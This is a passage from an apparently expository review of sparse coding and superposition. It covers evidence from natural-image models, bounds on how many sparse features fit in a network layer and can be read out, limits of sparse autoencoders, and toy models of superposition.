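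The real data were 9-by-9 patches from 36 photographs. Berkes and colleagues whitened the patches (removing correlations and equalizing variances) and used PCA to reduce their 81 dimensions to 36. Across 20 levels of sparseness, the dictionaries had only 1 to 1.3 times as many atoms as dimensions, or at most about 47 atoms, with slightly more under sparser priors. The sampling estimate of the marginal likelihood rose steadily as the prior became sparser and was highest at $\alpha = 2.09$, very near the point where the prior's variance becomes infinite. The atoms of that model were the familiar localized edges.

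The lower bound had the opposite trend on photographs, so the finding about sparseness depends on the sampling method, which Berkes and colleagues had checked only in two dimensions. They were also unsure about the prior, which at low $\alpha$ gives a small probability to enormous latents that photographs may never contain. This could distort the fit, and they left open whether other priors would give the same answers. Their tests on artificial data could not resolve this because they generated the latents from the same prior. Turner, Berkes and Sahani nevertheless concluded in a related 2008 abstract, *Finding the optimal sparse, overcomplete model for natural images by model selection*, that linear sparse coding cannot explain why the primary visual cortex has 100 to 300 times as many neurons as the relay that supplies it.

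The doubt about the prior was justified. In *Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler* (2012), Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge learned the distribution of each latent from the photographs along with the dictionary. The dictionary again came out barely overcomplete when they fixed a Laplacian prior, but grew to three or four times as many atoms as dimensions when they learned the distributions. They then scored the models on 10,000 unseen patches. On patches of 8 by 8 pixels, doubling the size of a complete dictionary improved the score by 0.11 bits per pixel, and doubling it again added only 0.03.

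The learned distributions were extremely sparse, with most values close to zero and an occasional outlier. This is better evidence for sparsity than the Student-t result, because the model could have learned Gaussian latents instead.

By contrast, another 2012 paper, Zoran and Weiss's *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves*, found that a dictionary with twice as many atoms as dimensions had a slightly lower held-out likelihood than a complete one. A larger dictionary can always match a smaller one if its spare atoms are shrunk to zero, so the lower likelihood presumably reflects imperfect training or overfitting and is weak evidence about photographs.

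Results from compression studies are more favorable to overcomplete dictionaries. In *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture* (2000), Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki learned a few small patterns that repeat at every position and scale of an image. Three patterns per scale give as many latents as pixels, so four make the dictionary overcomplete. At a fixed number of bits, the signal-to-noise ratio was 11.9 decibels with four patterns, compared with 11.2 for three learned patterns and 11.4 for the better of two standard wavelets. The squared error was about 15% lower with four patterns than with three. The advantage disappeared at higher compression.

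This result conflicts less with Berkes and colleagues' findings than it seems to. A fourth pattern adds a third more latents, so the dictionary was about 1.33 times overcomplete, close to the highest overcompleteness that Berkes and colleagues found. With six patterns the dictionary was twice overcomplete, but its atoms were no more narrowly tuned to orientation than with four.

*Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (Olshausen, 2013) enlarged the dictionary to nearly ten times as many atoms as dimensions. New kinds of atoms appeared, and the sum of absolute latents needed for a given accuracy fell. Some decrease was expected, because adding atoms to a dictionary can never raise the minimum of that sum for any data. Noise removal improved only modestly. Even if images do need more atoms than dimensions, the number of atoms would not be the number of causes, because a single boundary needs different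 atoms as it moves.

### Dependent latents

Under the sparse prior, the latents are independent. Eichhorn and colleagues measured how close a linear code can come to making them independent. They used the multi-information, which is the sum of the entropies of the individual latents minus their joint entropy, and is zero only if the latents are independent. The joint entropy is hard to estimate, but volume-preserving linear transforms don't change it, so comparing such transforms requires only the entropies of the individual latents.

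They used 7-by-7 patches from photographs taken around Bristol and compared ICA with a transform that removes correlations between pairs of pixels and then rotates the result at random. On gray patches, the random transform lowered the multi-information by 3.13 bits per dimension relative to raw pixels. ICA lowered it by only another 0.077 bits, or 2.39% of ICA's total reduction. On color patches, the share was 3.20%. ICA's advantage was also about 3% on larger patches.

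Earlier studies had reported much bigger advantages. Lewicki and Olshausen found that learned atoms were 15 to 20% better than traditional ones, but Eichhorn and colleagues pointed out that the images in that study had already been filtered in a way that removes many of the pairwise correlations. Another study found an advantage of more than 100% on the color photographs that Eichhorn and colleagues used, but they could neither reproduce nor explain this result.

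A small percentage need not mean a small effect, since the total includes the strong correlation between neighboring pixels, which any reasonable model captures. Eichhorn and colleagues considered this objection, but they found that patches drawn from the ICA model looked no more like photographs than patches drawn from the model with a random transform. They also compared ICA with a spherically symmetric model, which assumes that the density of a decorrelated patch depends only on the length of its vector. This model has two adjustable parameters, while the rotation in ICA alone has more than a thousand for gray patches. The average log-loss, where lower is better, was 1.94 bits per dimension for the random transform, 1.85 for ICA and 1.65 for the spherical model. The spherical model therefore gives a typical gray patch several hundred times the probability density that ICA does. Rotating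 the atoms doesn't change the spherical model's likelihood, so edge-shaped atoms have no advantage in it.

Eichhorn and colleagues also tested independence directly. They computed ICA latents for many patches and shuffled each latent separately among the patches. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each latent but destroys any dependence between them, so it would not change their joint distribution if they were already independent. They then converted the shuffled latents to the random basis, where each value is a weighted sum of all the ICA latents. These sums were close to Gaussian, as sums of many independent variables usually are. The same sums for real patches were roughly Laplacian, so the ICA latents of real patches can't be independent.

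### Heavy tails from shared contrast

The heavy tails of those random sums need an explanation that does not depend on the choice of atoms, and contrast supplies one. Some patches show gravel in sunlight while others show haze, and a change in contrast scales all the latents of a patch together. The Gaussian scale mixture builds this into its formula:

$$x = z\,u$$

Here $u$ is a vector drawn from a Gaussian and $z$ is a positive number, drawn separately for each patch, that sets its contrast.

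For a filter whose output on $u$ has mean zero and variance 1, the output on $x$ has variance $E[z^2]$ and fourth moment $3E[z^4]$, so

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{3\,E[z^4]}{(E[z^2])^2}$$

The kurtosis is 3 if every patch has the same contrast. If nine patches in ten have contrast 1 and the tenth has contrast 5, then $E[z^2] = 3.4$ and $E[z^4] = 63.4$, and the kurtosis is about 16.5. Huang and Mumford measured 17.4 for differences between adjacent pixels. Yet the model's latents are not sparse in the intended sense, because within a patch they are Gaussian and no small group of them accounts for the image. The model is also consistent with Ruderman and Bialek's finding that brightness values in photographs become roughly Gaussian after division by the local standard deviation.

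The Student-t prior is closely related to the Gaussian scale mixture, but it has a separate random variance for each latent rather than one random scale for the whole patch. Given its variance, each latent is Gaussian. Heavy tails in single latents are consistent with both models, but comparing likelihoods can distinguish them. Theis and colleagues included both kinds of model in their comparison.

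| Model of 8-by-8 patches | Log-likelihood, bits per pixel (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.96 |
| Sparse coding, as many atoms as dimensions | 1.25 |
| Sparse coding, 2 times as many | 1.36 |
| Sparse coding, 4 times as many | 1.39 |
| One Gaussian scale mixture | 1.41 |
| Product of Student-t distributions, 4 times as many filters | 1.49 |

The single scale mixture has very few parameters, yet it beat even the largest sparse coding dictionary. The best model in the table applies many filters to the patch and multiplies together a heavy-tailed function of each output. It is overcomplete, but its latents are not independent and it does not model the patch as a sum of causes, so its success does not support the image assumption.

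In 2008, Sinz and Bethge, in *The Conjoint Effect of Divisive Normalization and Orientation Selectivity on Redundancy Reduction*, estimated how much atoms and contrast each contribute. They replaced the length of the patch vector with

$$\|y\|_p = \left(\sum_i |y_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 2$, $\|y\|_p$ is the ordinary length, and the choice of atoms makes no difference. For $p < 2$, it is smallest when a few latents carry most of the activity, so the model assigns higher probability to such patches and the choice of atoms matters. Each patch was rescaled according to $\|y\|_p$ to remove the effect of contrast, much as neurons in the visual system adjust their gain.

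Their best model combined edge-shaped filters with this rescaling. Whitening with deliberately mixed filters achieved 91.0% of that model's reduction in redundancy. Edge-shaped filters without rescaling achieved 94.2%, and mixed filters with rescaling achieved 98.6%. Edge-shaped filters therefore added about 3 percentage points without rescaling and 1.4 with it.

These results leave some room for sparsity. The best $p$ was as low as about 1.2 for some filters, so activity was concentrated on fewer latents than a purely spherical model predicts. When Sinz and Bethge optimized the filters of the combined model from a random start, they again obtained edges. Contrast and edges aren't entirely separate explanations, because a boundary between light and dark surfaces raises the contrast of its patch. A scale mixture describes how contrast varies but not why, and the patches it generates have hardly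 any visible structure.

### Choosing a surface instead of adding atoms

Zoran and Weiss obtained both a better likelihood and recognizable structure from a Gaussian mixture. Their model picks one of 200 components at random and draws the patch from that component's Gaussian, which has its own covariance matrix. They scored it in bits per pixel on 992 patches from photographs they had not used for training. It matched or beat all eight other models, which included ICA, overcomplete sparse coding and a Gaussian scale mixture, and only a more elaborate nonlinear model came close. ICA was barely better than PCA with the same Laplacian latents, which agrees with what Eichhorn and colleagues found.

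A mixture this size has about 400,000 parameters for 8-by-8 patches, against about 4,000 for a complete dictionary. Testing on unseen patches guards against overfitting, but a flexible model can score well without revealing much about the world. So Zoran and Weiss varied the number of components to see where the gains came from. Two components were enough to beat ICA. They had nearly the same patterns and differed mainly by a constant factor in strength, so the mixture had learned to represent contrast. With eight to ten components, it matched the scale mixture. Later components specialized in textures, and some of the rarer ones in boundaries. In a boundary component, most of the variation lay on one side of a line across the patch.

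To explain the boundary components, Zoran and Weiss built a small version of the dead leaves model, in which opaque surfaces cover one another. A coin toss decides whether a patch is flat or has an edge. A flat patch is a Gaussian texture multiplied by a random contrast, plus a random mean brightness. An edge patch takes two independent flat patches and a line at a random angle and position, and shows one patch on each side of the line. Once the line and the contrasts are fixed, pixels on opposite sides are independent. If the pixels are listed one side at a time, the covariance matrix is

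$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \Sigma_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The main patterns of variation of such a matrix are zero on one side of the line, as in the learned boundary components. Each combination of line and contrasts gives one Gaussian, so the whole model is a Gaussian mixture.

Zoran and Weiss then trained the other models on patches from this artificial world. The mixture again did considerably better than PCA, ICA and the scale mixture. ICA learned edge filters that they called "astonishingly similar" to those it learns from photographs, even though the patches were not sums of independent sparse causes. Edge-shaped atoms are the most famous result of sparse coding, but this experiment makes them much weaker evidence that natural images are sums of such causes.

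Zoran and Weiss's occlusion model adds edges to the scale mixture. This improved the likelihood by about 0.1 bits per pixel, which made the model as good as a mixture with 32 components but clearly worse than one with 200. They suspected that either the textures or the straight edges were too simple. Occlusion accounts for the kind of structure that sparse coding misses, but this model captures only part of it.

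The rule for combining causes also affects how many a patch seems to have. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, fitted two models in which each atom is either present or absent. The additive model sums the active atoms. In the occlusive model, each pixel takes its value from the strongest active atom there, which roughly imitates one object hiding another. Both models learned their sparsity from the same patches. The additive model used seven or eight atoms per patch on average, while the occlusive model used four or five. The occlusive atoms usually corresponded to visible edges and corners, while the additive atoms did so less often.

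Ordinary sparse coding had by far the smallest reconstruction errors on the example patches that Bornschein and colleagues displayed, but it added and subtracted many atoms that did not match any particular feature of the image. They did not rank the models by likelihood, so their comparison cannot establish that the smaller number of active atoms is correct.

### Where this leaves the image assumption

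Among models that represent an image as a sum of independent latents, the sparse ones fit photographs best, even when the shape of the prior is learned from the data. This supports the claim that few causes are active at once, but only within this class of models, since models with shared contrast fit better and leave less for sparsity to explain.

Independence has weak support, even as an approximation. The shuffling test rules it out for ICA, and simple models that don't assume independence have higher likelihoods than sparse coding. It is also doubtful that contributions add. A sum can reconstruct an opaque scene, but a model that selects between surfaces predicts photographs better. The fits provide little evidence about whether atoms stand for separate causes, because edge-shaped atoms also emerge from patches generated in a different way.

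The claim that causes greatly outnumber dimensions has the least support. In models fitted to photographs, likelihood improves little beyond somewhere between 1 and 2 atoms per dimension. Elhage and colleagues imagined perhaps a thousand atoms per neuron for a language model, far more than the image results support.

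## What the mathematics guarantees about compression and recovery

Models fitted to photographs gain little from more than one or two atoms per dimension, but the superposition hypothesis requires a layer to represent many more features than it has dimensions. This raises three mathematical questions. Can $n$ sparse features fit in $m$ dimensions? Can someone who knows the feature directions recover the features' values from the activations? If the directions are unknown, do the activations determine them?

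The calculations below assume a layer of width 4,096, as in the 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, and a million features, of which 10 or 50 are active at once. The million is a round number, since nobody has counted a real model's features.

### Fitting a million directions into 4,096 dimensions

Suppose every feature direction has length 1, and collect the inner products of all pairs in an $n \times n$ matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, and each other entry is the overlap between two features. The directions lie in $m$ dimensions, so at most $m$ eigenvalues of this matrix differ from zero, and they add up to $n$. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $m$ are equal, which makes it at least $n^2/m$. That sum also equals the sum of all squared entries. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the $n(n-1)$ other entries gives the smallest possible mean squared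 overlap. The largest overlap $\mu$ can't be below its square root:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

This is the Welch bound. In the example it is 0.0156, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees. Adding features hardly raises it, because it never exceeds $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 1/64 here. Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain that directions attain the bound only if they form an equiangular tight frame, in which all pairs overlap equally. Such frames exist only for special combinations of $m$ and $n$.

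Random directions do reasonably well. Their typical overlap is also about $1/\sqrt{m}$, though the worst of the 500 billion pairs overlap more. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the largest overlap is below about 0.125 with 99% probability.

Small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee that sums of several directions remain distinct. The three color directions at 120 degrees are as far apart as a plane allows, yet a dark red and a salmon map to the same point. To keep all combinations of up to $k$ features distinct, every set of $2k$ directions must be linearly independent. Otherwise some weighted sum of $2k$ directions is zero, and moving half its terms to the other side of the equation gives two combinations with the same activation. Random directions meet this condition once $m$ reaches $2k$, so with perfect precision 100 dimensions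 would be enough for 50 active features.

Real activations have limited precision, so it makes more sense to count information. Specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes about 780 bits, and specifying which 10 takes about 180. For $k$ active features out of $n$, the number of bits grows roughly as $k \log(n/k)$, and the width needed for reliable recovery is of the same order.

With $k$ fixed, this formula lets the number of features grow exponentially with width. But $k$ may not stay fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is active on a fixed fraction $p$ of inputs, adding features also adds active features, and the number that fits grows only in proportion to the width. If each feature is active on one input in 20,000, the formula allows about 8 million features at width 4,096. At one input in 1,000 it allows about 590,000, fewer than the million in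 the example. (Both figures set the formula's unknown constant to 1.)

### Reading the values back

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, covers the case where the directions are known. Its standard method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. For suitable directions, including most random ones, this exactly recovers every list with at most $k$ nonzero values when the width is of order $k\log(n/k)$.

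Basis pursuit has to solve a new optimization problem for each activation. A neuron in the next layer only takes a fixed weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues therefore separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions $w_j$. Linear access means that a fixed reading vector $b_i$ recovers the value of feature $i$ from the activation $h$:

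$$b_i \cdot h = \sum_j f_j\,(b_i \cdot w_j)$$

The term with $j = i$ is the signal, and the other terms are interference. The error must be below $\varepsilon$ for every feature and every combination of up to $k$ active features with values between −1 and 1.

A width $m$ of order $k^2 \log n$ is sufficient. If the reading vectors equal the feature directions and no overlap exceeds $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can't produce an error above $\varepsilon$. Doubling $k$ halves the permitted overlap, which takes four times the width because random overlaps shrink as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

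It is harder to prove that no cleverer choice of directions and reading vectors does much better. The proof has four steps.

1. Put all the products $b_i \cdot w_j$ in an $n \times n$ matrix. Its diagonal is close to 1 and its rank is at most $m$.
2. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a matrix like this with low rank must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. Applying the theorem to every subset of about $n/(4k+1)$ features shows that each subset contains an interfering pair.
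3. If every subset of that size contains such a pair, there must be many pairs overall. Some feature therefore gets interference above $\varepsilon/k$ from at least $2k$ others.
4. At least $k$ of those push the reading in the same direction. When they are all active together, the error exceeds $\varepsilon$.

The resulting lower bound on the width is of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$, which is nearly quadratic in $k$. With natural logarithms and all constants dropped, the formulas give these widths for a million features:

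| Readout | Formula | $k=10$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, sufficient | $k\log(n/k)$ | 115 | 495 |
| One linear map, necessary | $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ | 500 | 6,300 |
| One linear map, sufficient | $k^2\log n$ | 1,400 | 35,000 |

A width of 4,096 exceeds every figure for 10 active features. For 50, it is well above the figure for basis pursuit but below the figure for a linear map. So a layer could hold features that an optimization can recover but that no single linear map can read in every case.

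The dropped constants could change these conclusions. For example, a constant of 9 would raise the figure of 495 above 4,096. For random directions, Garg and colleagues' proof shows that a width of $4k^2 \ln n/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, or about 22,000 for 10 active features and an error of 0.5. At width 4,096, their construction guarantees that accuracy for only four active features.

The lower bound also covers a limited range of $k$. Shi and colleagues state it for $k$ of order $\log n$ at most. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so the bound may not cover 50 active features. In Garg and colleagues' version, the permitted error must exceed $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/n}$. That is 0.07 for $k = 10$ but 0.79 for $k = 50$, which is too large to separate a feature at 0 from one at 1. A companion theorem covers on-or-off features classified by a threshold. It gives the same order of width and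 requires only that $k$ be below $\sqrt{n}$, or 1,000 here, so it is the better basis for the case of 50. Under that theorem, adding a bias and a ReLU does not reduce the required width, so the limit also applies to a sparse autoencoder's encoder, which consists of exactly these parts.

### Typical inputs are easier

The lower bound concerns the worst combination of features, which may never occur in real text. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features and asks how often random directions fail to represent it. Without noise, the chance that any reading is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\delta$ if

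$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

This width grows linearly with $k$. For an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it is about 1,500 for 10 active features and 7,600 for 50. At width 4,096, the formula allows up to 26 active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for on-or-off features read through a ReLU. If the active set is random and the directions are well spread, the readout identifies up to order $m/\log n$ active features with high probability. If it must work for every possible set, the limit is only of order $\sqrt{m}$, even for equiangular tight frames.

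Beyond such a guarantee, a rough calculation still gives few false detections. With random directions and 50 features at value 1, an inactive feature's reading has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{50/4096}$, or about 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 is about 4.5 standard deviations away, so about three of the million inactive features would pass it by chance. That may be tolerable alongside 50 correct detections. With 10 active features, there would be almost no false detections.

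These figures assume that the set of active features is independent of the features' directions. Training could violate this assumption by giving features that tend to occur together either well-separated directions or similar ones.

Whether features count as recovered also depends on the definition of recovery. Shi and colleagues derive a limit on linear readouts which implies that, for uncorrelated features, the average $R^2$ is at most $m/n$, or 0.004 in the example, however sparse the features are. Yet a threshold on a linear reading detects 10 active features almost perfectly. Both results hold because each feature is active on only one input in 100,000, and the small errors on all the other inputs add up to far more than the feature's own variance. Under Prieto and colleagues' definition, a million uncorrelated features in this layer could be in non-linear superposition, but linear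 superposition on that scale would require correlated features.

Linear access only requires each reading vector to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions. The feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular vectors, then add one long vector to all the feature directions and a different long vector to all the reading vectors. The feature directions then all point almost the same way, but the readings remain accurate. This can't happen if all the vectors have length close to 1. The result helps explain why an SAE's encoder weights often differ from its atoms, since the direction used to read a feature need not be the direction that represents it.

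### When the data determine the dictionary

Interpretability researchers know neither the reading vectors nor the feature directions. They have only activations, and must infer the dictionary and the latents together. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the answer is unique, up to the order and scale of the atoms, under three conditions:

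1. Every data point is an exact weighted sum of at most $k$ atoms.
2. Every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent.
3. The data contain enough points from every possible set of $k$ atoms. For randomly drawn latents, $k+1$ points per set are enough.

If only one atom is active at a time, every data point lies along an atom, so the atoms' directions are visible in the data. If two are active, points that share the same pair fill a plane, and each atom lies along the line where the planes containing it meet. Any other dictionary with the same number of atoms and at most two active per point must produce the same planes, and therefore the same lines.

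Meeting the third condition would take about $3 \times 10^{54}$ activations, because a million atoms taken 10 at a time form about $3 \times 10^{53}$ sets. This number is sufficient, and far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem guarantees nothing for any dataset that a person could collect. Many combinations of features would also never occur in real text.

Cohen and Gillis (2018) showed in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that far fewer data points are needed when the dictionary has no more atoms than dimensions. If a fixed share of the latents is zero, the number of well-spread data points need only grow in proportion to the number of atoms. They left overcomplete dictionaries, which superposition requires, for later work. They also gave a counterexample to a published uniqueness theorem. It consists of nine points in three dimensions, three on each of three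 planes, and two different dictionaries explain them equally well. Such coincidences have probability zero for random points, but real data need not be random in that sense.

Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that used a random matrix to compress 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs to half as many numbers, then learned a dictionary from the compressed data. The atoms looked like noise, but when the experimenters correlated each latent with the original patches, the familiar edge patterns reappeared. Sparse coding had found the same latents despite the compression, as interpretability researchers hope it will in a network. The experimenters could check this only because they had the original patches.

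### Whether sparse autoencoders find the right answer

Even when a unique correct answer exists, an SAE may miss it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simple SAE that has no bias or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. It assumes independent, nonnegative features whose directions never have a positive overlap. Under these assumptions, the SAE's best solution recovers every feature value only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost no input has more than one active feature.

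One of their examples places three features at 120 degrees in a plane, with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE has the right directions but returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss comes from how the features are stored. The three directions sum to zero, so values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same activation, and no decoder could tell the two cases apart. But if 0.4, 0.2 and 0 were the true values, basis pursuit restricted to nonnegative values would recover them exactly, while the SAE would still return 0.3, 0 and 0 because it computes its latents in one pass.

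The theorem assumes that no two feature directions overlap positively, which limits where it applies. At most $2m$ directions in $m$ dimensions can meet this condition, or 8,192 features at width 4,096. With a million features, some must overlap positively, so the theorem doesn't apply. It does show that Cui and colleagues' SAE can fail even in a relatively favorable geometry.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) covers a wider family of methods, including SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. It approximates the reconstruction error by considering very sparse features one at a time. If there are more latents than features, many solutions bring this approximate error to zero, and some recover none of the true directions. In an artificial test with four known directions, training reached nearly zero error with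 atoms that matched none of them.

A simpler construction shows why reconstruction alone is a weak test. In a 4,096-dimensional space, an SAE can have two latents for each of 4,096 perpendicular axes, one for each sign. These 8,192 latents reconstruct every activation exactly, however the axes are rotated. About half of the latents are active each time, so a strict limit on how many can be active would exclude this solution. Hillar and Sommer's theorem assumes such a limit, and also that the rival dictionary has no more atoms than the true one, so it doesn't conflict with Tang and colleagues' result.

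Training can also get stuck even when a perfect solution exists. In another of Tang and colleagues' examples, two features lie along the two axes of a plane. One latent responds to both and has an atom halfway between them, while the other latent never activates. As long as the same latent responds to both features, adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. Tang and colleagues propose tying some atoms to known directions, which helps but requires information that researchers usually lack.

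*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most positive result. It models each activation as a sum of a few feature directions with nonnegative weights. In its example, "muddy footprint" and "broken window" combine to help a language model predict the word "burglary". The paper's training method adjusts each latent's bias to control how often the latent is active and to keep it from becoming permanently inactive. If the data follow the model and meet further conditions, the method provably recovers all the features, even when they outnumber the dimensions.

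Chen and colleagues also ran an improved version of the method on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it found more consistent features across training runs than a common alternative did. This consistency is an advantage because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts can disagree. But the proof covers only the simpler version and data drawn from the assumed model. Nobody has shown that the language model's activations satisfy the proof's conditions.

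### Do networks recover the variables behind their data?

All of these results depend on the assumption that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Klindt and colleagues give a three-step theoretical argument for expecting this.

1. A network trained to classify its inputs recovers the variables that generated them, up to a linear map.
2. If those variables are sparse and outnumber the dimensions of the activation, sparse coding can separate them again.
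3. Nobody knows the true variables behind real data, so measures of how interpretable the latents are have to stand in for a direct check.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves the theorem used in the first step. In its model, every image starts as a point $z$ on a sphere in $m$-dimensional space. Each class has a center on the sphere, and its members scatter around that center. A function $g$ turns $z into an image. This function may be very complicated, but it never turns two different points into the same image. A network $f$ turns the image into $m$ numbers, from which a linear classifier predicts the class. If there are enough well-spread classes, and the network and classifier together reach the lowest possible value of the standard classification loss, then $f(g(z))$ is a linear function of $z$.

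This result means that learning class labels can be enough to undo the process that generated the images. Reizinger and colleagues also found that measurable stand-ins for such variables can be linearly decoded from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, which is some evidence for linear representation in practice.

The theorem assumes as many variables as dimensions, so it is not evidence for superposition. The variables then don't need to share dimensions, and an ordinary matrix inverse can undo the linear map. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch with superposition. The theorem can't simply be extended to more variables than dimensions, because a linear map from $n$ dimensions to fewer must send some different points to the same activation. With sparse variables, the points that actually occur could still have different activations. But the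 theorem's variables lie on a sphere, where a typical point has no coordinate equal to zero, so they are not sparse. The second step needs sparse variables that outnumber the dimensions, and the first step's proof of linearity does not apply to them.

The theorem also has smaller limitations. It assumes the lowest possible loss, which real training may not reach, and it concerns the layer that feeds the classifier, whereas researchers often apply SAEs to middle layers. Recovery up to a linear map also doesn't identify individual variables, because a rotated set of variables meets the same condition.

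Klindt and colleagues also raise a problem with representing a scene only as a sum of features. The sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same for a blue triangle beside a red square as for a red triangle beside a blue square. A network that tells the two scenes apart must represent something more, such as a separate feature for "blue triangle". Such combined features would greatly increase $n$ and would not be the simple variables that generated the scene.

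### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems show that superposition is possible if features are sparse and linear. A layer can then represent far more features than it has dimensions, later layers can read many of them, and under strict conditions an outside observer can find their directions. But the theorems assume sparsity and linearity, so they can't show that a trained network has sparse, linear features.

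Image dictionaries have the same limit. Even if a theorem guaranteed that only one sparse dictionary fits a set of photographs, the dictionary's atoms need not be the causes of the images. Zoran and Weiss's edge-shaped atoms, for example, are not the causes of the artificial patches they came from. But researchers can check the causes of images independently, by making the patches themselves or by measuring the surfaces in a real scene. The closest equivalent for networks is to train small ones on artificial data, where the experimenters choose the features and know when each is active.

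## Experiments on small networks with known features

### The toy model of superposition

Most later experiments copy a model that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. Its input is a list $f$ of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with a chosen probability and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

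$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared error $\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ weights the error on feature $i$. The loss has no explicit term for superposition. Training can omit feature $i$ by shrinking $w_i$ to zero, give the feature its own dimension, or let its direction overlap with others.

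Elhage and colleagues made the features sparse because they believed real features are sparse. They wrote that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and they cited Olshausen's work on natural images as support. They therefore built the assumption that natural images have sparse causes into their network experiments.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network learns depends on how often the features are zero. If they are never zero, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and doesn't represent the other three, much as in PCA. When features are zero 80% of the time, it represents four of them as two pairs that point in opposite directions, and leaves out the fifth. At 90%, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never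 represents more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are.

One way to describe these arrangements is by the share of a dimension that each feature occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

This capacity is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others, 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon, and the capacities add up to at most $m$. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average capacity stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. Some features formed triangles or tetrahedra, which take up more than half a dimension per feature, or pentagons, which take up less. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to the toy model, and later work with other losses and data has produced different shapes.

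### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a network stores two on-or-off features, each on 5% of the time, in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU readout recovers each feature with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. The best linear readout reaches only 0.5, because each feature supplies half the variance of $h$. Whether sharing one dimension is worthwhile depends on the total squared error over both features.

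| Storage and readout | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Keep one feature, guess 0 for the other | 0.05 |
| Keep one feature, guess the mean for the other | 0.0475 |
| Store both, best linear readout | 0.0475 |
| Store both, ReLU readout | 0.005 |

Keeping only one feature means missing the other whenever it is on, which gives an expected error of 0.05. Sharing with a ReLU readout fails only when both features are on, which happens with probability 0.0025. Both features are then wrong, so the expected error is 0.005. With a linear readout, sharing only splits the error between the two features, so a linear network gains nothing from it.

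The advantage shrinks as the features become more common. Sharing with the ReLU readout has an expected loss of $2p^2$, which is less than the loss of $p$ from leaving one feature out when each feature is on less than half the time. If the network outputs the mean of the missing feature, sharing is better only when each feature is on less than one third of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size with features of varying importance and found that the networks switched suddenly from one arrangement to another as sparsity changed.

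### Why kurtosis must exceed 3

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found an exact threshold in a related model. Their network has to compute $\sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features. If the features are independent, with mean zero, variance 1 and kurtosis $\kappa$, the expected squared error is

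$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \left(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum is the error from giving features too much or too little weight, and the second is interference. Kurtosis multiplies only the first, because a feature's extreme values magnify its own error, while interference needs two features to be large at once.

With two features of importance 1 and a single neuron, giving the neuron to one feature leaves an error of $\kappa - 1$. If the features share it equally, with the best choice of weights, the error is $4(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$. This is smaller exactly when $\kappa > 3$. The two errors are equal at $\kappa = 3$, the kurtosis of a Gaussian.

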